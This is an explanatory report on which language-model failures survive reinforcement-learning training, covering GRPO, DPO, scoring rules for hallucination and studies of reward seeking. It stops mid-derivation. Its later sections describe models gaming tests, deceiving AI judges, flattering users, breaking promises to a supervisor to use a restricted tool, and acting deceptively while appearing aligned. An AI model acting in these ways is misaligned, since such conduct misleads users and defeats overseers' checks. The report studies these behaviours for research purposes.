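# Which failure modes of language models persist under reinforcement-learning training

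## How language models are trained and four ways they fail

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers change by training the model in stages. The later stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the parameters shift to make high-scoring answers more likely.

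After all of this training, models still invent facts, agree with users who are wrong, exploit flaws in the tests that score them, and fail when someone rewords a question or tries to mislead them. Researchers disagree about whether RL removes these failures, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Much of the disagreement depends on what changes the model at each stage.

### The stages of training

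In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The text is the only signal, and nobody labels any of it as true or false.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Because a base model learns by imitation, it also picks up people's mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*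 that a model should know about a misconception half of all people hold, but should not assert it half the time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model by imitation, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Lambert describes this stage as teaching format and laying the base for following instructions. Training depends only on how well the model matches the examples and doesn't use answers the model generates itself.

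The next stage is preference training, classically done by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters towards higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. This process trains the language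 model on predicted human preferences, which often favour true answers but are not guaranteed to.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. For each answer, let Δ be the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the frozen copy. Training minimises −log σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected)), where σ is the logistic function from above and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The parameters change most on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

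Strictly speaking, DPO is not RL, and Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free". The model writes no new answers during training, so there is nothing to score. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that these typically come from a different model or from people.

The distinction between DPO and RLHF matters because much of the evidence on sycophancy concerns DPO. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy in three open model families across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Two of the families used DPO for the preference stage, and the third used a closely related method called APO. The results from that stage are good evidence about preference data but weaker evidence about RLHF, where the model's own attempts are scored and change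 as the model does.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. For maths questions, the model had to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the answer key. For programming questions, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Attempts that kept their reasoning between the required tags earned a further reward of equal weight. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The first model from this process, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

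Writing, advice and most conversation have no answer key, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another language model as the judge. DeepSeek used a version of this for the general-purpose part of R1, the successor to R1-Zero. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. Guo and colleagues kept the 66,000 pairs on which the average verdict was clear and trained a reward model on them. With this method, any bias the judge has toward length, confidence or flattery can carry over into the score. The team guarded against length bias by making the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length.

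Developers do not always run the stages in this order. R1's training began with a small amount of SFT, followed by RL on checkable questions, more SFT, and a last round of RL with mixed rewards. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two of the families that Yang and colleagues examined, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. "Before RL" and "after RL" therefore mean different things for different models.

### One update with GRPO

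Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the RL stages. The older PPO needs an extra network to predict the model's average reward on a question. GRPO instead estimates it by having the model answer the question several times and averaging the rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts for a maths problem, where a rollout is one complete attempt, including the written reasoning. Two reach the right answer and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the group average is 2/8, or 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each score to get the rollout's advantage, which is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for the correct rollouts and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for the wrong ones. The advantages sum to zero across the group (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25). GRPO then updates the parameters to make the two correct rollouts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with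 a weight of 0.25 each. The updated model writes the next set of rollouts.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this form of the algorithm and point out that it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The decisive step in an argument therefore gets as much credit as the filler around it, and a false claim in the reasoning gets credit when the final answer is correct.

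Many versions, including the one DeepSeek used for R1, also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. With two correct out of eight the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The effect of the division depends on how many rollouts succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Correct, after division | Wrong, after division |
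|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

After division, the weight on a correct rollout is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts over the number of correct ones. A lone success in a group of eight gets more than two and a half times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats this disproportionate weight as a flaw in the method. A rare success gets the extra weight whether it came from a sound solution, a lucky guess or a trick.

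In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight rollouts get the same score, so every advantage is 0 and the scores don't change the model's parameters. The average is 0 if all eight are wrong, which makes each advantage 0 − 0, and 1 if all eight are right, which makes each advantage 1 − 1. Mishra and colleagues write that such questions "contribute nothing to learning". According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), all-wrong groups are common early in training and on hard tasks, and all-right groups are common once a model has mastered a task. The paper also describes a method called DAPO that detects these groups and samples again.

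Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as RLHF does. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty can still change the parameters when every advantage is zero. The penalty contains no information about which answers were right. Some variants drop the group average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses one that gives +1 to each correct rollout and −1 to each wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group. Under this variant, the model still learns from an all-wrong group, because training makes the wrong answers less likely and so slightly raises the chance of a right one, provided that chance wasn't zero to begin with.

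RL adjusts the probability of things the model has done, so it never scores a behaviour that doesn't appear in a rollout. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems that a model practically never solves the "dead zone". This set can be large, since ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in one hard set within 16 attempts. Similarly, if a developer rewards "I don't know" on questions beyond the model's knowledge but the model guesses every time, it never receives the reward. Bad habits are limited in the same way, so a model that never tampers with its tests during training gets no reward for tampering.

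"Never" is a strong condition, however. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand rollouts has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a given group of eight. But R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step (16 for each of 32 questions) over 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million. A one-in-a-thousand behaviour should turn up about every second step, and a one-in-a-million behaviour a handful of times over the whole run. So a failure can be too rare to notice in ordinary testing and still be common enough to appear in RL training.

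Developers can also help a model produce a behaviour that it does not produce on its own. SFT examples can demonstrate the behaviour, and DPO can raise the probability of an answer that the model would not have written, because the answer comes from a dataset. *Max Out GRPO Signal* instead supplies the opening of a worked solution so that the model sometimes completes the rest. Training on one behaviour can also change another that was never reinforced, because all of a model's behaviours depend on the same parameters.

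### The four failures

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona. Instead of hallucinating, a model can answer correctly or abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to guess. To abstain well, it needs calibration, a match between how confident it is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct.

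Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in a way that makes an answer less accurate or advice worse. For example, a model works out a sum correctly, the user objects with a different figure, and the model apologises and adopts the user's figure. Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind and counted only cases where the model abandoned a right answer, because giving way to a user who has a point is not clearly an error.

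Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. Asked for a program that sorts lists, a model might write one that passes every test by recognising the test lists and printing stored answers, without sorting anything. Learned reward models can also be hacked. Guo and colleagues did not use them for maths and code because they had seen models exploit them in large RL runs. In R1's final training stage, they used the preference reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

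Brittleness is failure caused by changes that should not matter, such as rewording or repetition, or by input designed to mislead. R1, for instance, consistently performed worse when its prompt included a few solved examples, a standard way of helping a model. Guo and colleagues also report that the model was open to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

A single answer can fit two of these categories. If a reward model scores flattery highly, a flattering answer is sycophancy from the user's point of view and reward hacking from the developer's. Researchers who count failures have to pick one category, and their totals depend partly on which they pick.

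### What can happen to a failure under reinforcement learning

Suppose a model cheats on 20 of every 100 programming tasks by editing the file that contains the tests. Its developers put it through a round of RL and measure again. If it now cheats on none, RL has removed the failure. If it cheats on 5, RL has reduced the failure. If it still cheats on about 20, the failure is unchanged, and if it cheats on 40, the failure has increased.

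Finally, training may replace the failure with a less visible form of it. For example, the model may stop editing the test file, where the developers look, and instead write code that handles only the cases in the tests. The count of edited files then falls to zero, but the model cheats as often as before. Because the count would also fall to zero if training had removed the failure, developers need a different measure to tell the two outcomes apart.

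In the rest of this report, a failure persists if training leaves it unchanged, increases it or replaces it with a less visible form. A reduced failure does not count as persisting, but it may still matter a lot. A model whose rate of false answers falls from 10% to 1% still gives 10,000 false answers a day if people ask it a million questions a day.

It is difficult to show that training has removed a failure completely. If a test finds no failures in 300 independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether a failure appears to have declined also depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison, because it can be rarer after RL than in the base model but more common than after SFT. Comparing the model with the checkpoint immediately before RL isolates the effect of RL.

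## The view that reinforcement learning can remove these failures

The best-developed argument for this view concerns hallucination and starts from a flaw in supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, its list of known limitations included that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. One reason OpenAI gave was that supervised training misleads a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the example answers reflect what their human writers know.

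### Schulman's argument about imitation

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT, developed this point in his 2023 talk "RL and Truthfulness". According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, he views a pre-trained model as containing a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use them.

Suppose the SFT examples include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned that fact in pre-training, the example teaches it to report what it knows. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", but the pre-training text never mentioned the film. Although the answer is correct, this example teaches the model to produce a likely-sounding title when it doesn't know the real one.

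Writing the training examples more carefully does not prevent hallucination, because the writers don't know which facts the model has learned. Copying a stronger model's answers doesn't prevent it either, because the stronger model has learned different facts. For this reason, Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often.

RL avoids the problem because the model writes the answers itself. If it invents titles for films it has no information about, most are wrong and score badly, while answers based on facts it has learned are mostly right and score well. Nobody has to know in advance which questions the model has the facts to answer. Goldberg (April 2023) restated the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and concluded that truthful answering requires RL, since supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

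In Schulman's account, SFT is still useful because its examples can show the model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. RL then teaches the model when to do so. Goldberg also recommends SFT before RL, since RL cannot reward an "I don't know" that the model never writes.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that training which changes all of a model's parameters can simply add the missing fact, so the model learns the title "Solo" without picking up a bad habit. Goldberg's post partly answers this. Memorising one pair does no harm, but developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and generalising from such a pair would teach it to make things up. The other objection was based on OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which lists Schulman as an author and reports fewer hallucinations after SFT than after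 RLHF. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. Even so, the result counts against the view that RLHF as OpenAI then practised it was already curing hallucination.

Schulman made a more limited claim, and The Decoder reports several caveats from his talk. OpenAI's raters chose the better of two answers, which gives little information about how much better it was. They often lacked the facts to check a claim, and a long answer might contain one error among many true statements. RLHF therefore rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". In an interview with Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, Schulman said that a full fix would be challenging and that much of it would involve looking up and citing sources.

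### Forecasts that hallucination would fade

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more confident. In HackerNoon's *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*, conducted shortly before GPT-4's release in March 2023, he was "quite hopeful" that simply improving the RLHF step would teach ChatGPT not to hallucinate, and he saw "quite a high chance" that this would solve the problem completely. His reasoning was similar to Schulman's. He argued that pre-training already gives a model the knowledge it needs but does little to make its outputs good, and that RLHF works on the outputs. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, held the opposite view of what language models lack.

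In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in New Delhi that the hallucination problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*, reported this remark and a July post in which Bill Gates was optimistic that models could learn to distinguish fact from fiction "over time". Also in June, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", and the AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against it. According to Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, Marcus then complained that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

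In April 2024, Raza Habib of the startup Humanloop predicted that hallucinations would be solvable within a year. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, quotes Habib as saying that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before preference training, which then undoes this. On this view, developers would only have to preserve the existing calibration.

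These dates have passed, and models still hallucinate. But Altman's forecast is too vague to judge, and the verdict on Suleyman's depends on whether one accepts the 20%. The missed deadlines are also weak evidence about what RL could do with a different reward. The most detailed statement of the optimistic case, published by OpenAI and Georgia Tech in September 2025, is mainly about that possibility.

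### Why a base model hallucinates

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) first explains why pre-training produces false statements even when all the training text is true. The proof turns the problem of writing text into one of labelling statements as valid or invalid.

The plausible statements a model might write fall into two sets, valid statements, V, and errors, E. Training text is assumed to come from a distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ gives to E.

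For the labelling problem, half the test statements come from p and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the labeller. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of labels that are wrong (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"). Then:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

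The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the statements above the cut-off.

The factor of 2 comes from considering each kind of labelling mistake separately. If the labeller accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the labeller rejects valid statements, some of the probability in the distribution of true text falls on statements below the cut-off of 1/|E|, and a well-calibrated model gives those statements about the same total probability. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest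 falls on errors.

A single birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose the training sample doesn't include a certain person's date of birth, so there is one valid date and 364 errors. Without any information about the date, the model assigns each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the labeller rejects the true date as well as the 364 errors, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound then implies that err is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

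A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1. Pre-training tends to reduce δ, because when a model puts too much or too little probability above the cut-off, rescaling that probability improves its predictions of the training text. Later training stages have a different objective and may not preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models". They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

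### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into something one can count. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. With at least 99% probability, a model trained on N examples has

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthday facts wrong. The correction for sample size matters less as N grows. It takes about 12 percentage points off the bound at a million examples and half a point at a billion.

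The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the sample has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample occur only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next birthday will belong to somebody who isn't in the sample, and the model can only guess it. The model may well memorise the birthdays that occur once, so the bound doesn't imply that it gets those wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises everything it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to sr, so the bound cannot be much higher.

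Language models can correct some errors by learning to reason. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which had much more RL training, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model rather than a missing fact. Reasoning cannot recover a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday, so the only honest response in that case is to abstain.

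### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers score models. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should never leave a blank. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

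Suppose two models know the same things, but one abstains when unsure and never hallucinates, while the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher on nearly every leaderboard, so developers who select and tune models for leaderboard scores end up favouring it. The paper therefore argues that adding more hallucination tests would probably help little. A single test can stop a model from opening every reply with "Certainly" because that habit hardly affects its other scores, whereas abstaining lowers most of them.

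This argument is about benchmarks, but a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else has the same effect in RL training. If a group of eight rollouts on a hard question contains one right guess, five wrong guesses and two abstentions, the average reward is 0.125. Under the plain form of GRPO, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.125, the same as a wrong guess. The six guesses together get +0.25 and the two abstentions −0.25, so the update favours guessing even though five of the six guesses were wrong.

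### The scoring rule

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

If q is the model's chance of being right, answering is better than abstaining when the expected score, q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t. Cancelling −qt from both sides leaves q > t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

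For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but by their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 from answering. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With t = 0 there is no penalty and the expected score is q, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, including a random birthday, which has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

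| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

With a penalty of 3, the average score of the eight rollouts falls to −1.75. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.75, and each wrong guess gets −1.25. The one right guess still has the highest advantage, at +2.75, but the advantages of the six guesses now add up to −3.5 and those of the two abstentions to +3.5.

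Goldberg had suggested a similar reward in 2023, with a high score for right answers, a low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, and warned that it was "not easy to get right". Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, and that established benchmarks should adopt the rule. When the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty for errors. Stating it lets a model adjust when it abstains, so the same model can be best at every threshold.

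A fixed penalty for errors still rewards some guessing. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, mentions an evaluation in which the AI company Anthropic deducted one point for each error. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so a model still gains by answering whenever it is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The right threshold also depends on how the model is used, since a wrong birthday may be harmless in conversation but dangerous in a hospital.

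### What the argument assumes

The rule works only if the model can distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from the ones it isn't. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half its questions and 35% on the other half, and t is 0.75. If it can tell the two groups apart, it answers the first, abstains on the second and averages +0.4 points per question. If it can't, its chance of being right on any question is 65%, so its best option is to abstain on all of them, for a score of zero. OpenAI reported a problem of this kind at ChatGPT's launch, when training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly.

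Some evidence supports the assumption. Schulman thought that models could judge their own knowledge, at least on simple questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good after pre-training and worse after RL. The charts support Habib's point that there is information for RL to preserve, but they also show that RL can damage it. Multiple-choice questions are also an easy case, because the model only has to divide its confidence among four answers.

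The scorer must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it marks every right answer as correct, but also a share f of the wrong ones. If an answer marked correct earns 1 point, one marked wrong loses 3, and abstaining earns 0, then at f = 20% a wrong answer loses 2.2 points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score once confidence exceeds about 69%, instead of 75% with a perfect scorer. At f = 75%, a wrong answer loses nothing on average, so always guessing scores at least as well as abstaining. In general, the penalty stops discouraging guesses when f reaches t, the confidence threshold with a perfect scorer.

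For arithmetic with an answer key, f can be close to zero. For a biography or medical advice it may be large, and OpenAI conceded in its launch notes that RL training then had "no source of truth". Schulman told Manke, in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that the models were trained to produce a message that gets high approval from a human reader. Approval is a poor substitute for the scoring rule, under which a wrong answer must score a set amount below an abstention. A reward model trained on choices between pairs of answers learns the size of that gap from how consistently people prefer one answer to the other, regardless of how much harm the error would do.

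### What this view predicts

Schulman, Sutskever, and Kalai and colleagues were mainly concerned with hallucination. Their view predicts that RL should reduce false answers when a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. Raising the confidence threshold for answering should reduce them further, though the model would also withhold some right answers. If errors and abstentions both score zero, confident guessing should persist. A model that kept guessing when its confidence was far below the threshold, even after long training with an accurate scorer, would be evidence against the view.

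The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. When answers are scored against a key, a model that drops a right answer under pressure loses the point even if the user is pleased. RL should therefore reduce this behaviour if the training questions include users who push back. This does not hold when the scores come from people who like agreement. Schulman told Chauhan that random noise in raters' choices worried him less than consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A preference for agreement would be another such bias.

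Reward hacking is a harder case for this view, because more RL against the same faulty test should not remove it. In the procedure Schulman described to Chauhan, developers run some RL, collect new human comparisons once the model begins to exploit flaws in the reward model, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat. On this account, a particular exploit should disappear after developers correct the score, but hacking as a whole should decline only if they correct flaws faster than the model finds new ones.

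The view predicts that reinforcement learning will make models less brittle to the kinds of variation included in training. If developers pose the same question in many wordings and add misleading prompts, a model that changes a right answer for no good reason loses reward. The prediction is much weaker for unfamiliar prompts. Kalai and colleagues list prompts that differ substantially from the training text as a separate cause of error. A penalty for wrong answers helps on such prompts only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

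## The view that reinforcement learning creates failures its reward cannot see

Schulman's remedy for hallucination needs a scorer that can tell true answers from false ones. Researchers who are more pessimistic about RL accept his reasoning but doubt that developers can build such a scorer for most of what they want from a model. People want answers that are true, useful, safe and well written, but training reduces all of this to one number or a pass mark, so very different answers can get the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a flawed scorer that rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. RL with that scorer does not favour the valid proof.

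Schulman's procedure of retraining the reward model on newly found exploits may not solve this. According to Wang and colleagues, a model and its scorer adapt to each other over repeated rounds, which often makes the scorer's blind spots persist.

### A characteristic failure for each signal

In August 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed that each kind of training signal causes a characteristic failure in models. Byrnes relied on other people's reports about current models and invited corrections.

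In pre-training and SFT, models imitate text and pick up the vices of the people who wrote it. Byrnes's example is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RL training. It picked fights, showed jealousy and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.

Training models on human approval, as RLHF and DPO do, leads to flattery because people often prefer the answer they want to hear. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for praising its users.

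In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), automatic checks lead to what Byrnes calls "literal genie" behaviour. The model is rewarded when its program passes the tests, regardless of how it got the program to pass, so training reinforces ruthless methods as readily as honest ones. Byrnes cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

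RLAIF leads models to trick the AI judge. A judge that reads the work can roughly follow the purpose of the task, so a crudely literal answer scores badly. But on a hard task the judge may lose track, and a model can then score better by hiding the problems in its answer than by being honest about them. Byrnes sees this pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes models that barely try on tasks that are very hard to check.

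This scheme doesn't list hallucination separately, but it fits under imitation. If Anyone Builds It's *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of an online supplement to a book on AI risk, uses the example of legal briefs. In real briefs, lawyers cite cases and never admit that they don't know the law, so a model that doesn't know the precedents stays closest to its training text by inventing some. Later training could in principle correct this, but according to the supplement, training for user satisfaction left hallucination in place and added flattery.

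Readers questioned the boundaries Byrnes drew between training signals. One argued that only imitation is distinct, since the other three signals all use a scorer as a stand-in for what developers want. Another asked why human and AI judges should produce different failures, when human raters at AI companies also grade long transcripts against written criteria. Byrnes replied that the tactics that work on a person and those that work on a language model overlap but aren't identical.

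Byrnes also pointed out that SFT can pass on a failure that RL produced. If developers fine-tune a new model on transcripts from a model that cheats on its tests, the new model can learn to cheat without any RL of its own.

### Models trained with several graders

Companies now commonly grade the same model with both automatic checks and AI judges. Byrnes predicts that such a model will infer from context which kind of grading it faces, and that it will be ruthlessly literal when it expects an automatic check and deceptive when it expects an AI judge.

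One reader proposed a different outcome for tasks that both graders score. A model asked to repair a program could delete the failing test, which would pass the test suite but be rejected by the judge. It could also write a persuasive account of a repair that doesn't work, which the judge may approve even though the tests fail. Code that handles only the tested inputs can get past both graders if it comes with a plausible explanation. On this reasoning, the second grader removes many failures, but those that remain are the hardest to catch.

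The same reader suggested deciding between the two accounts by looking at failures on tasks scored by both graders. A mixture of crude literalism and empty persuasion would support Byrnes, while failures that consistently satisfy both graders and still miss the point of the task would support the alternative. Both accounts could be true, since a model might change its behaviour between tasks with different graders and still learn to satisfy both graders where they overlap. How developers combine the scores also matters, because if they add the two instead of requiring a pass from each, behaviour that fools only one grader still earns part of the reward.

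*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the essay that prompted Byrnes's account, received a more hopeful reply. According to that reply, a model cannot easily predict what the grader rewards when the criteria are complex and the training tasks resemble real use, so doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well.

Researchers have direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise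 a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. At an earlier checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports. In both tests the documents supplied the belief about the grader, so the results don't show that a model works out for itself whether a script or an AI judge will score it.

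*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compares kinds of grader more directly. The experimenters gave an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, pairs of prompts stating that either a script or a person would evaluate the answer. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts, then added or subtracted it while the model did other tasks. A reader reran one fictional scenario, and the model took a lethal action in 88% of attempts when steered towards the script and 54% when steered towards the person. A random change of the same size gave 72% and 66%.

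Steering towards the script did not always make the model less restrained. In text adventure games, the model deceived and manipulated less, perhaps because a script, unlike a person, cannot be manipulated. This loosely matches Byrnes's distinction between literalism and trickery. However, the prompts varied both the grader and the criterion, since the script checked for the correct answer while the person rated overall quality. The reader who separated the two found that each accounted for some of the effects.

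*RL creates split personas* describes how a model could also switch behaviour without reasoning about graders. When a training task rewards cheating, the update makes cheating more likely both in general and specifically in similar situations. Updates from other tasks cancel much of the general change but leave part of the change specific to those situations. A reply to the post quotes Anthropic's risk report on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained on many real reward hacks. That model took harmful and deceptive actions for reward but appeared aligned in contexts where nothing drew attention to grading.

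### How reward changes the probability of an answer

None of these accounts covers how strongly a reward will amplify a habit, but this can be derived in a few steps for RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Fix one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

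average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

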